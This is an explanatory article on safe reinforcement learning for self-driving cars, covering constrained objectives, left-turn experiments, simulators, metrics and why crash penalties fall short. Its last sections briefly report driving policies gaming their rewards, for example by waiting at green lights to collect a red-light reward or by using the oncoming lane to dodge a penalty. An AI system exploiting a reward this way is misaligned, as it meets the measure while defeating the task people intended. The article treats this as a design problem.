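# Safe reinforcement learning for self-driving cars: methods, test scenarios and generalisation

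## What does safe reinforcement learning mean for a self-driving car?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to keep harmful events below a limit. For a self-driving car, the score usually rewards progress along the route, and the harmful events include collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. Most of the trial and error takes place in simulated traffic. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as high performance within safety constraints "during training and deployment". A method can do well on safety during training and badly during deployment, or the reverse.

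### One manoeuvre as an example

In countries that drive on the right, a car making an unprotected left turn crosses the path of oncoming traffic with no green arrow to hold that traffic back. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), a classification of 21 driving behaviours, gives this turn the highest overall safety load. The car has to track the time until each oncoming vehicle arrives, people in the near and far crosswalks, the signal, and opposing vehicles that are also turning left. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses the turn as its test scene for similar reasons.

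A useful policy must complete the turn as well as avoid collisions, since a car that never turned would avoid most of them. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026) simulated the turn across dense traffic in which oncoming drivers might yield or keep their speed. One planner ended in deadlock and another waited needlessly. The proposed planner makes small movements to test whether an oncoming driver will yield. In 20 runs it had no collisions and one deadlock, but 20 runs are far too few to establish a low collision rate.

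Hu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving*, turned the manoeuvre into a learning problem, set at a four-way intersection without signals in the traffic simulator SUMO. At each time step the program receives a **state**, a description of the current situation. Here it consists of 26 numbers: the speed and heading of the ego vehicle (the car the program controls), plus the distance, direction, speed and heading of each of the six nearest vehicles within 200 metres. The program then outputs an **action**, here a single number for how hard to accelerate or brake. The simulator moves all the vehicles forward and returns a **reward**, here the ego vehicle's speed divided by ten, with 1 subtracted if it has collided. An **episode** is one attempt at the turn, from start to success, failure or timeout, and training took 1,000 episodes.

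The **policy**, written π, is the learned rule that turns states into actions, usually a neural network. To improve it, the program needs **exploration**, which means trying actions whose results it does not yet know. A car that has only entered six-second gaps has to try a five-second gap to learn that five seconds is enough, but if it keeps exploring this way, it will eventually enter a gap that is too short.

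Speed at this instant is a poor guide to a good turn. A car waiting at the line earns nothing now, but it may be about to get a wide gap. The **value function** captures this: it gives the total future reward that the policy can expect, on average, from a given state. A **discount** factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Hu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. Training then looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total:

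J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and E is the average over many episodes.

### Adding a limit on harm

Crashes enter this objective only through the one point that each collision takes off the reward. A designer who relies on such a penalty has to decide how much speed a crash is worth. Another option is to keep a separate account of harm and set a limit on it. A **cost** c counts unsafe events; in the left turn it is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Its expected discounted total has the same form as before:

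J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

A **constrained Markov decision process** is the problem of maximising J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is a limit the designer chooses. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. This is only approximately true for the left turn, because the 26 numbers include an oncoming car's speed but not whether its driver has been braking for the past two seconds.

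If a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, J_C is close to the probability of a crash, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out. A limit of d = 0.01 then means roughly one crash per hundred turns. This figure is only approximate because discounting gives later crashes less weight. With γ at 0.99, a crash on the hundredth step adds only 0.37 to the total, so a policy that crashed at that point in 2.7% of its turns would still satisfy the limit. In a task that always ends, a designer can avoid this by not discounting the cost. The mathematics works for any d, including a reckless one, so the limit that would be acceptable on a public road has to be decided separately.

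J_C is also an average, so a policy can meet the limit overall and still exceed it in some episodes. Suppose the cost counts seconds spent too close to another vehicle, with a limit of one second per turn. A policy that keeps its distance in four turns and spends five seconds too close in the fifth meets the limit exactly. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven ways of writing the constraint, several of them stricter. One limits the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode. Another requires the total cost to stay within the limit in every episode, with probability one. The strictest apply at every time step, and their threshold may change between steps, as a speed limit does during a drive.

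Some of these versions imply others. The probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the expected number also limits the probability. But it requires more caution than limiting the probability directly, because a single bad turn with five unsafe steps counts five times.

A safety constraint that applies at every step might require a car to keep a minimum distance from other vehicles. This is closer to what most people mean by safe driving, but it is much harder to guarantee because it depends on what other drivers do, and even a stationary car can be hit. Many designers enforce such limits with a separate safety layer that checks each action.

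### Safe while learning, or safe afterwards?

The left-turn experiment by Hu and colleagues shows that safety during training and safety of the finished policy can differ widely. Soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm with no explicit safety constraint, crashed about 167 times during training and produced a policy that crashed in about 1% of turns in the lighter of two traffic settings. A variant with a Lagrange multiplier, which adjusts the penalty for unsafe outcomes, reached the same 1% after about 83 crashes. A third method, which uses a learned model of traffic to predict and penalise dangerous outcomes, had the fewest training crashes, about 51, but its finished policy crashed in about 4% of turns. The ranking of the finished policies is shaky because results varied considerably between the five training runs (the 4% has a standard deviation of three percentage points). Still, training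 crashes and the final policy's crash rate clearly need to be measured separately.

Crashes during training matter more on a road than in a simulator, where they only use up computing time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Kendall and colleagues let a modified Renault Twizy learn to keep its lane on a 250-metre stretch of road. For cases like this, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies problems in which the constraints must hold with probability one even during training. Developers don't need that guarantee for a policy that learns only in simulation and never changes after release, but they do need evidence that it will still behave well in real traffic.

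### What the policy controls, and what it is told

Cars that use reinforcement learning differ in what the learned policy controls. In the survey by Li and colleagues, some policies only choose a manoeuvre, such as "wait" or "go" at the left turn, and leave the execution to conventional control software. Others plan a path, either by picking one from a set of candidates or by setting the parameters of a curve. A third group outputs steering and acceleration directly. Layered designs combine a slow policy for manoeuvres with a fast one for control. In the Hu experiment, the policy controls only acceleration.

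Each choice has drawbacks. A policy restricted to a few commands may have no good option in an awkward situation, and sudden switches between commands make the driving jerky. Direct control is more flexible, but small changes in the input can produce large changes in the output. An advantage of a path is that other software can inspect it before the car moves.

The input matters at least as much for safety. According to Li and colleagues, the most common inputs are positions, speeds and similar quantities that perception software has already extracted from the sensors. In the SUMO experiment, the simulator supplies these numbers directly, so the experiment assumes perfect perception. The 1% collision rate therefore means that the policy chose badly in about one in a hundred turns when given the true positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles. It does not cover a motorcycle that the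 camera missed or a car hidden behind a truck, and the 26 input numbers do not include pedestrians. Perfect perception still leaves an important uncertainty, because exact positions do not reveal whether an oncoming driver intends to yield.

### Why not just copy human drivers?

Imitation learning is the main alternative to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, engineers record human drivers and train a network to predict the human's action from the situation. This needs no reward function and no exploration, so training causes no crashes. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) traces behaviour cloning back to ALVINN, an early network that mapped camera images to steering commands.

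The training data contain only situations that human drivers got into. If the drivers in the recordings always accelerate briskly through the left turn, an imitator that accelerates slightly too gently will end up halfway across the oncoming lane with a car closer than in any recording. It has no example to follow there, so its next error is likely to be larger.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard analysis of this compounding. Let ε be the probability of a mistake per step in situations the expert visits, and T the number of steps. A first mistake at step t can spoil all T − t remaining steps. Summed over every possible t, the total grows with the square of T, and the proven worst case is T²ε. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, an episode would average 0.1 mistakes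 if they were isolated, but up to 10 if they compounded.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the learner drive, asks the expert what the learner should have done in the situations it reached, and retrains on the enlarged dataset. The bound becomes roughly uTε, where u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover, u is small and errors grow only in proportion to T. In a left turn, u can be large, because the expert cannot recover once the learner has pulled out in front of a car that cannot stop.

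Theorists reach very different conclusions about how general the problem is, depending on their assumptions. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove that behaviour cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it is trained with the logarithmic loss and the network can represent the expert. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that such guarantees require matching the expert more exactly than is feasible when actions are continuous, as steering and braking are. They construct systems in which any smooth, deterministic imitator's error grows exponentially with the number of steps, even though the system itself dampens disturbances. These systems are worst cases, not models of a car, and committing to several actions at a time, using more complex random policies, or collecting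 more varied expert data can avoid the exponential growth. The negative result also covers reinforcement learning from a fixed set of expert recordings, so a reward function is not enough without interaction with the environment.

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes low prediction error on recordings as necessary but not sufficient for driving. The policy also has to pass a closed-loop test, in which its own actions determine the situations it meets next. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains in such a loop from the start, so the policy practises recovering from its own errors. But it depends on a reward that someone has to write, a weakness that *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes even in recent systems.

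The best direct comparison here comes from Waymo, the driverless-taxi company. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments, and counted a failure whenever the car collided or left the road. These are the results after training on the most difficult tenth of the data:

| Training method | Failures, hardest 1% of segments | Failures, all segments | Progress relative to the human, all segments |
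|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Both combined | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

Reinforcement learning alone did better than behaviour cloning on the hardest segments but worse over all segments. It also swerved more, accelerated abruptly and made less progress along the route. Combining the two methods led to the fewest failures on both the hardest segments and all segments. Some of these failures may be artefacts of the simulation, because the other road users repeated their recorded movements and could not react. In 15 of the 40 failures that Lu and colleagues classified, another vehicle hit the car after the car had left the recorded path.

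So the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning is not exclusive, and neither one settles the safety question by itself. The methods that address it directly intervene at different points:

| Method family | Where it acts | Effect on the left turn |
|---|---|---|
| Crash penalty | The reward | A collision lowers the score |
| Constrained policy optimisation | The training objective | Expected collisions must stay below d |
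| Cautious exploration | Actions during training | The car avoids trying gaps that look too dangerous |
| Risk and uncertainty estimation | Predictions of what an action will lead to | Rare bad outcomes and unfamiliar situations weigh more |
| Safety layer | Each action, just before the car carries it out | Braking replaces an unsafe "go" |
| Large-scale simulated driving | The amount and variety of experience | The policy practises on far more gaps and drivers |

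## On which driving scenes are these methods trained and tested?

Researchers commonly train and test driving policies on about half a dozen scenes, including the unprotected left turn. The simplest is car following, where the policy controls only the car's speed behind another vehicle. In a typical design from the survey by Li and colleagues, the policy receives the car's speed, the difference in speed between the two vehicles and the gap between them. The reward favours a safe distance and discourages jerk (abrupt changes in acceleration).

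In a highway lane change, the policy also has to account for traffic in the neighbouring lanes. It usually receives the positions and speeds of the nearest six or eight vehicles and chooses between moving left, moving right and staying in lane. On an on-ramp, the car has to find a gap before its lane ends, so the policy also needs the road's geometry as input. At an unsignalised intersection, vehicles arrive from several directions with no traffic light to separate them. A roundabout combines these tasks, since the car merges on entry, may change lanes inside and has to reach the outer lane before its exit.

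The scenes also differ in the safe options they leave a cautious policy. A car that cannot find a safe lane change can usually stay in its lane and lose a few seconds. A car at an intersection can wait at the line, but once it is halfway across, stopping may be the most dangerous option. A 1% collision rate on a highway is therefore not comparable with a 1% rate at an intersection.

### Where the roads and traffic come from

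Besides SUMO, which provided the left turn in the previous section, five simulators are widely used. Highway-env and MetaDrive generate roads with code, and CARLA has hand-built towns with realistic graphics. The other two start from recordings of real traffic. nuPlan uses its own recordings, and *Waymax* (2023) introduced a fast simulator that uses the Waymo Open Motion Dataset.

| Simulator | Roads | Other drivers | Typical episode | What the policy observes |
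|---|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Simple highways, merges, roundabouts and intersections | Formulas for following and changing lanes | 40 seconds on the default highway | Positions and speeds of the ego vehicle and four neighbours, by default |
| MetaDrive | Random combinations of curves, ramps, intersections and roundabouts; also imported real maps | A car-following formula, or recorded movements | Often at most 1,000 steps (100 seconds) | Simulated laser distances, own motion and the route ahead |
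| CARLA | Hand-built towns | A built-in traffic program, or the researcher's own scripts | From 8 seconds for an intersection to 300 for a route | Anything from four numbers to camera images and laser scans |
| nuPlan | Maps of areas in four cities | Recorded movements, or a car-following formula | 15 seconds | Positions and speeds of road users, a map and traffic lights |
| Waymax | Maps from the Waymo dataset | Recorded movements, or a car-following formula | About 8 seconds | Much the same as in nuPlan |

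The Waymo dataset contains more than 100,000 segments of 20 seconds each, according to *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025). For nuPlan, Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (*Towards learning-based planning*, 2024) collected 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, and sorted the situations into 73 types. The recordings include situations that a designer of artificial roads might not think of, such as double parking in Boston and crowded pick-up points outside casinos in Las Vegas.

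Karnchanachari and colleagues left night driving and heavy rain out of nuPlan because these conditions would have degraded the automatic labelling of road users. To work out where a vehicle was at a given moment, the labelling software could also use what the sensors recorded afterwards, which a moving car cannot do. A policy in nuPlan therefore receives cleaner information than it would get on the road.

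Episode length also affects what a test can detect. A 15-second run can show whether a car handles one merge, but not whether it gets stuck a minute later. A 300-second route gives small errors more time to accumulate, though most of it may be uneventful.

### What about a hundred CARLA studies did

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers around 100 papers that use CARLA. More than 80% rely on model-free methods, which learn from experience without building an explicit model of how the traffic will respond. Soft actor-critic, used in the left-turn experiment, is one of these methods. The review includes only IEEE and ACM papers and excludes work that trains several cars together, so the share may differ in the wider literature.

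Most studies use only a few of CARLA's ten official towns, particularly Town01 and Town02, which have simple urban layouts. Roundabouts (in Town03) and multi-lane highways (in Town04 to Town06) appear less often. Some researchers build their own roads instead, such as a three-lane highway or a street where a parked van hides a pedestrian.

The amount of traffic varies widely between studies. In one, there is a single car ahead and the policy controls only throttle and brake, while another places up to 450 vehicles and pedestrians around a T-junction. Some policies learn to avoid poles and fences but never encounter a moving vehicle. Delavari and colleagues criticise studies that omit cyclists and pedestrians, keep the weather fixed, or test in only one town.

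The rule for ending an episode also affects the results. Most studies end an episode at a collision, and many also set a time limit, which may be 8 seconds or 300. Some end it if the car has barely moved for 30 to 60 seconds. A policy that waits for a gap will fail under a short limit and pass under a long one, so success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

### Six common measures, and how they can disagree

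Delavari and colleagues counted 95 different evaluation metrics. Six of the most useful are:

- **Success rate**: the share of episodes in which the car completes its task without failure.
- **Collision rate**: usually the share of episodes with a collision.
- **Route completion**: the percentage of the planned route that the car covers.
- **Driving score**: route completion reduced by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. In the long-standing formula of the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition, a collision with another vehicle multiplies the score by 0.6 and running a red light by 0.7.
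- **Time to collision**: the time until two road users would hit each other if both kept their present motion. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of 2 seconds.
- **Cumulative cost**: the total of the cost c over an episode, which is comparable between studies only if c counts the same events.

Suppose two policies each attempt 100 left turns. Policy A completes 95 and crashes in 5. Policy B completes 88, crashes in 1, and is still waiting when time runs out in the other 11. For simplicity, every incomplete turn ends halfway along the route.

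| Metric | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 95% | 88% | A |
| Collision rate | 5% | 1% | B |
| Average route completion | 97.5% | 94% | A |
| Average driving score | 96.5 | 93.8 | A |

Policy A scores better than policy B on three of the four metrics, although it crashes five times as often. The driving score penalises crashes, but a run that crashes halfway still scores 30, while one that times out halfway scores 50. B's eleven timeouts therefore lower its score more than A's five crashes lower A's. If a longer time limit let B complete those eleven turns, B would lead on all four metrics, even though neither policy had changed.

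The closed-loop score in nuPlan is a weighted average multiplied by penalty factors for serious failures. The average combines time to collision (weight 5), progress (5), compliance with the speed limit (4) and comfort (2). The penalty factors can drop to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives against the traffic or makes hardly any progress. Collisions that the car does not cause do not affect the collision factor.

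A close call lowers the score much less. A run that gets zero for time to collision and full marks for everything else would score 11/16, or 69 out of 100. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) defines the success rate as the share of runs with a score above zero, so this run would also count as a success.

### Who drives the other cars?

Waymo's comparison of imitation and reinforcement learning used **log replay**, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. If the ego vehicle brakes where the human driver kept going, the recorded car behind will drive into it.

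Simulators often avoid such collisions with the **Intelligent Driver Model** (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s*/s)²]

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ the driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car ahead, s* the desired gap, and a the maximum acceleration. s* grows with speed and with the rate at which the car is closing in. With common settings (a minimum gap of 2 metres plus 1.5 seconds of travel), the desired gap is 17 metres when both cars are travelling at 10 metres per second. If another car cuts in at half that distance, the last term rises to 4 and the car behind brakes at more than three times a.

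The formula has no term for cars in adjacent lanes. Hagedorn and colleagues point out that IDM cars ignore a vehicle trying to change lanes, then brake too hard once it has moved over. A policy can exploit this by cutting in and relying on the other car to avoid a crash. In nuPlan, the formula controls only vehicles. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recordings in either mode, so they do not react to the ego vehicle.

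Learned traffic is meant to fix these faults by using a neural network trained on recorded driving. Hagedorn and colleagues used a network called SMART, which picks the most probable of 1,024 short movements for each vehicle every half second. Over eight seconds, cars controlled by SMART strayed an average of 0.75 metres from the paths of the real cars, compared with 9.6 metres for IDM cars. Peng and colleagues used a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing random noise. It controls the cars that interact most with the ego vehicle, and the other cars repeat their recorded movements.

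Both teams scored the same planners (software that decides where the car should go) on Test14-hard, a set of difficult nuPlan situations:

| Planner | IDM traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | SMART traffic, Hagedorn and colleagues | IDM traffic, Peng and colleagues | Diffusion traffic, Peng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 69 | 64 | 69 | 86 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 76 | 74 | 75 | 67 |
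| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 68 | 63 | 69 | 76 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 59 | 58 | 60 | 73 |

The two IDM columns agree to within a point, but the learned-traffic columns differ widely. With SMART traffic, every score drops and PDM-Closed stays ahead of the two imitation planners, but with diffusion traffic it falls behind both. Each team describes its traffic as more realistic than IDM, yet a developer would choose a different planner depending on which team's traffic they tested with.

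One probable reason is that many cars in the diffusion version replay the recording, so the traffic stays closer to it. The human path fits such traffic well, and so do planners that imitate humans. PDM-Closed is also at a disadvantage because Test14-hard was built from the situations in which it scored worst.

The scoring may add to the confusion. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) shows that some evaluation rules compare the planner with the recorded human driver. These rules penalise a planner that drives well but differently from the human, even in plain IDM traffic. The penalty grows as traffic becomes more reactive, because the human's path becomes harder to follow.

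Only one reinforcement learning planner has results for all three conditions on nuPlan's standard test set (log replay, IDM traffic and SMART traffic), and it did well in each. This planner, from *CaRL* (2025), scored 91.3 in log replay and 90.6 in IDM traffic. In their own tests, Hagedorn and colleagues measured 93 in IDM traffic and 90 in SMART traffic, the highest SMART score of any planner they tested. But the planner had trained with IDM cars, and in lane changes through dense traffic its score fell from 66 with IDM cars to 29 with SMART cars. That comparison covers only ten situations, some of which may have been nearly impossible once the gaps between cars closed.

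### One intersection in detail

*BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a large safety gain at an intersection with mixed traffic. Its method addresses conflicts between dangers, such as when a cyclist crossing ahead makes braking necessary but a car one metre behind makes it risky. Each danger has its own costs and limits, and each cost has a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises during training while the cost exceeds its limit. The standard version, PPO-Lagrangian, adds up all the weighted costs, so the pressure to brake and the pressure not to brake can cancel out.

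BAP-SRL (the first three letters stand for "Bayesian adaptive priority") multiplies each price by a weight w between 0 and 1. With the settings in the experiment, the formula is approximately:

w = q / (1 + q), where q = λ × e^ρ × e^(3Δ)

λ is the penalty multiplier, and Δ measures how much more dangerous the current action appears than the policy's usual behaviour. The fixed priority ρ is 0 for the cyclist, −1.5 for a car alongside and −2 for the car behind. If every λ is 1 and every Δ is 0, the weights are 0.50 for the cyclist, 0.18 for the car alongside and 0.12 for the car behind. If Δ for the car behind rises to 1, its weight rises to 0.73. The weights are used only during training.

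The policy collided in 9% of test episodes, compared with 23% for PPO-Lagrangian, 16.5% for the best alternative and 44% for PPO, the same basic algorithm without constraints. But the test was narrow in many ways:

| Aspect | Choice in the experiment | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | One four-way intersection with traffic lights, in CARLA's Town03 | Other intersections and other kinds of road |
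| Task | Going straight, turning left or turning right | Merging, roundabouts, longer routes |
| Main road users | A cyclist who runs a red light, a car one metre behind and a car alongside, plus background traffic | Pedestrians, or several cyclists, as the main hazard |
| Cyclist's behaviour | Starts when the ego vehicle is within 25 metres, then rushes (40%), yields (30%) or hesitates (30%) | Anything outside this script |
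| Sensing | Exact positions, speeds and types of road user, direct from the simulator | Sensor errors and hidden road users |
| Test episodes | 100 per method, according to the description | Rare kinds of collision |
| Training runs | Number not reported | Whether training again would give a similar policy |

The fixed priorities fit this script closely because the cyclist is the main danger in it. When Lian and colleagues gave all three road users the same priority, the collision rate doubled to 18%, and collisions with the cyclist rose from 2% to 9%. So most of the improvement over PPO-Lagrangian depends on a ranking the designers chose by hand. The ranking is sensible because cyclists are more vulnerable than people in cars, but a different intersection might need another one.

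The gain also varies by manoeuvre. Both methods succeeded in about 92% of left turns, but BAP-SRL succeeded more often in right turns (92% against 66%) and when going straight (90% against 78%). It also collided more often with the car alongside (4% against 1%) and gave a rougher ride than any other method compared.

Lian and colleagues give the collision rate as 9.00 ± 28.62%, but the second number is the standard deviation of individual outcomes (collision or no collision). It would be the same for any 9% rate, whether from 100 episodes or 100,000, so it does not show how precise the estimate is. The methods were apparently not all tested on the same number of episodes, because some of the other rates do not fit 100 episodes. A rate of 34.34% matches 34 collisions in 99 episodes, and 30.50% matches 61 in 200.

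Chance variation in the test episodes alone is still unlikely to explain the difference between 9 and 23 collisions per 100 episodes. Chance in training is harder to rule out, because results may vary between training runs, as in the SUMO left-turn experiment, and a single good run could account for part of BAP-SRL's lead.

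## Why is a penalty for crashing not enough?

The most direct way to discourage crashes is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever one happens. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites a dozen driving studies that do this, each with a penalty chosen by hand. The right size is hard to choose. If the penalty is too small, the car still earns more reward by driving recklessly. A large penalty makes the training signal very noisy and can teach the car not to drive at all.

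### Rare crashes make a noisy signal

*Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) describes the problem of noise. An episode's **return** is its total reward. Suppose an episode with a crash has a return of −r, where r is the penalty, and every other episode has a return between −1 and 1, depending on how well the manoeuvre went. If a crash has probability p, crashes contribute −p × r to the average return.

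A bold policy might complete five more left turns per hundred than a cautious one but crash once in 10,000 turns (p = 1/10,000). If each completed turn is worth 1 point and the crash penalty r is 100, the extra turns add an average of 0.05 points per turn and the crashes subtract 0.01, so training favours the bold policy. To rule out such trades in general, the designer has to make r at least of the order of 1/p, which is 10,000 here. Crashes then subtract an average of 1 point per turn.

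The variance of the return is the average of its square minus the square of its average. If all crash-free episodes return zero, this gives:

Var = pr² − (pr)² = p(1 − p)r²

With r = 1/p, the variance is 1/p − 1, or 9,999 in the example. Letting the other returns vary between −1 and 1 changes this by only a few units. So each time the policy becomes ten times safer, the penalty has to grow tenfold to stay equal to 1/p, and the variance also grows about tenfold.

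A variance near 10,000 means a standard deviation of about 100, whereas the returns of crash-free episodes differ by at most 2. The average return over 1,000 episodes still has a standard error of about 3, and reducing that to 0.1 would take a million episodes. The chance that 1,000 episodes contain no crash is (1 − 1/10,000)^1,000, or about 90%, and in those batches the bold policy looks better. Most of the other batches contain a single crash, which lowers the average return by 10, ten times the true expected loss.

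This noise reaches the policy through the gradient, the estimate of how to adjust the network. In the basic policy gradient method, the return multiplies the adjustment for every action in the episode, so one crash strongly discourages all the actions that came before it, including the sensible ones. A common remedy is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare crashes. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) describes the same difficulty in terms of data: most driving is uneventful and contributes almost nothing to the safety part of the gradient.

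The argument is much weaker at the crash rates in most published experiments. In the SUMO left turn, some trained policies crashed in about 1% of turns. At that rate a penalty of 100 is large enough, the variance is about 100, and 1,000 episodes contain around ten crashes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a crash probability of one in a billion, which means one crash per billion episodes on average. A penalty can therefore work well in simulation and stop working as the policy approaches the safety that a road requires.

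### A large penalty can teach the car to stand still

At the start of training the policy drives badly. Suppose it earns 1 point for completing a left turn, loses r points for a crash and gets nothing for waiting at the line. If it crashes with probability q whenever it goes, going earns (1 − q) − qr points on average. Going is better than waiting only if q is below 1/(1 + r).

With r = 10,000, turning has a higher expected reward than waiting only if the policy crashes in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 turns. A penalty this large would keep a nearly perfect policy careful, but a policy early in training that crashes in half its turns gets the most reward by staying where it is. It then gains no more experience of turning, so it never becomes good enough for turning to be the better choice.

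Designers run into milder versions of this problem. In *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the car learned to avoid collisions from a collision penalty but was "too conservative", so the designers added a reward for speed. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) penalises unnecessary stops by as much as it rewards correct stops at a red light or a crossing.

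### The crash rates that published rewards allow

The break-even point between driving and staying put also shows how much risk a reward function allows. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues calculated this point for published reward functions. They reviewed 19 publications and studied ten closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode, so they asked the researchers for the missing details.

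For each reward function they estimated the total for three drives: one that succeeds, one that goes well until a crash halfway, and one in which the car never moves. The break-even crash rate q is the rate at which driving and not moving have the same expected total:

total if parked = (1 − q) × total if successful + q × total if crashed

One of the ten was a reward function for crossing intersections, by Isele and colleagues. It gives +1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for every 0.2-second step. Knox and colleagues applied it to a left turn that takes four seconds:

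| Drive | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the turn | 1 − 20 × 0.01 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −10 − 10 × 0.01 | −10.1 |
| Never moves before the 20-second limit | −100 × 0.01 | −1 |

Solving for q gives 1.8/10.9, or about 17%, so a policy that crashes in about one turn out of six scores as well as a parked car. It drives about five full turns and half of another for each crash, which at 20 metres per turn is one crash every 0.11 km. The break-even rate also depends on the time limit. Isele and colleagues used a limit of 60 seconds when the view was blocked. With that limit, the parked car would score −3 and the break-even rate would double to about 35%, if the turn still took four seconds.

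This was one of the stricter reward functions. One of the ten tasks did not allow collisions, which left nine to compare. Seven of the nine give a higher total to a car that crashes halfway than to one that never moves, though one of the seven was for a racing game, where this matters less. Under the strictest, a car that crashes once every 1.02 km scores the same as one that never moves. Knox and colleagues estimate that this crash rate is about 2,000 times that of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. The human rate is a rough estimate based on crashes reported to the police, which leaves out minor bumps that a simulator would count, but these missing bumps cannot account for a factor of 2,000.

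A car trained with a reward function that fails this test will not necessarily seek out crashes. All nine functions give their highest total to a completed drive, and a crash usually ends the episode, so the car loses whatever it could still have earned. In the reward function published with the CARLA simulator, as Knox and colleagues reconstruct it, each metre of progress adds 1 point and wrecking the car subtracts 0.00002, but a crash halfway along a one-kilometre route also forfeits 500 points of progress. Even this loss is too small to discourage risky driving. An extra 1% risk of such a crash lowers the expected total by about 5 points, so six more metres of progress would outweigh it.

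Crash penalties are still small in recent work. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 points for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If a parked car scores zero, then counting only these rewards, a car that hit another vehicle in 71% of drives and arrived in the rest would still score better on average than one that stayed parked. In *CaRL*, a full route earns 100 points and a collision ends the episode and deducts 1 point, so a car that crashes halfway still keeps 49. The penalty is deliberately small so that a car early in training does not lose points by starting to drive.

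Knox and colleagues consider this defence of small penalties but argue that it doesn't justify keeping the penalty small permanently. They suggest starting from a policy that can already drive, or raising the penalty gradually to its proper size. Either could prevent the standstill, but the noise would remain, because by the time the penalty reaches full size the policy rarely crashes and the variance is at its highest.

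### Warning signals before the crash

Another approach is **reward shaping**, which adds rewards or penalties that guide the car towards good behaviour before the final outcome is known, so it does not have to crash to get feedback. For safety, the reward can penalise a short time to collision or following too closely. Delavari and colleagues found both penalties in CARLA studies.

Penalising near misses gives the program more frequent and less variable feedback. Suppose the car has a near miss in 1 of 100 turns, and 1 near miss in 100 becomes a crash, so the crash rate is again 1 in 10,000. A penalty of 100 points per near miss averages 1 point per turn, the same as a penalty of 10,000 points per crash. But the variance of the penalty per turn is about 100 instead of 10,000, and 1,000 turns contain about ten near misses but most likely no crashes. The program also learns which moment was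 dangerous.

In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a risk term based on the space around the car reduced collision rates at unsignalised intersections by an average of 21% compared with other reward functions, and the car also made more progress. In *DriveVLM-RL* (2026), a policy trained with a continuous risk signal learned to drive safely even with the crash penalty set to zero. Crashing still reduced the total reward in that test, because the car earned nothing after a collision.

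The calculation works only if near misses, as the designer measures them, lead to crashes at a steady rate. If the policy finds a way to crash without first registering a near miss, training will not discourage it. Shaped rewards have failed in this way with other driving rules. *CaRL* describes policies that learned to wait at green lights because a popular reward function rewarded them for standing still at red lights, and the light would soon turn red. In Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a policy used the oncoming lane to avoid a penalty for crossing the line at a red light.

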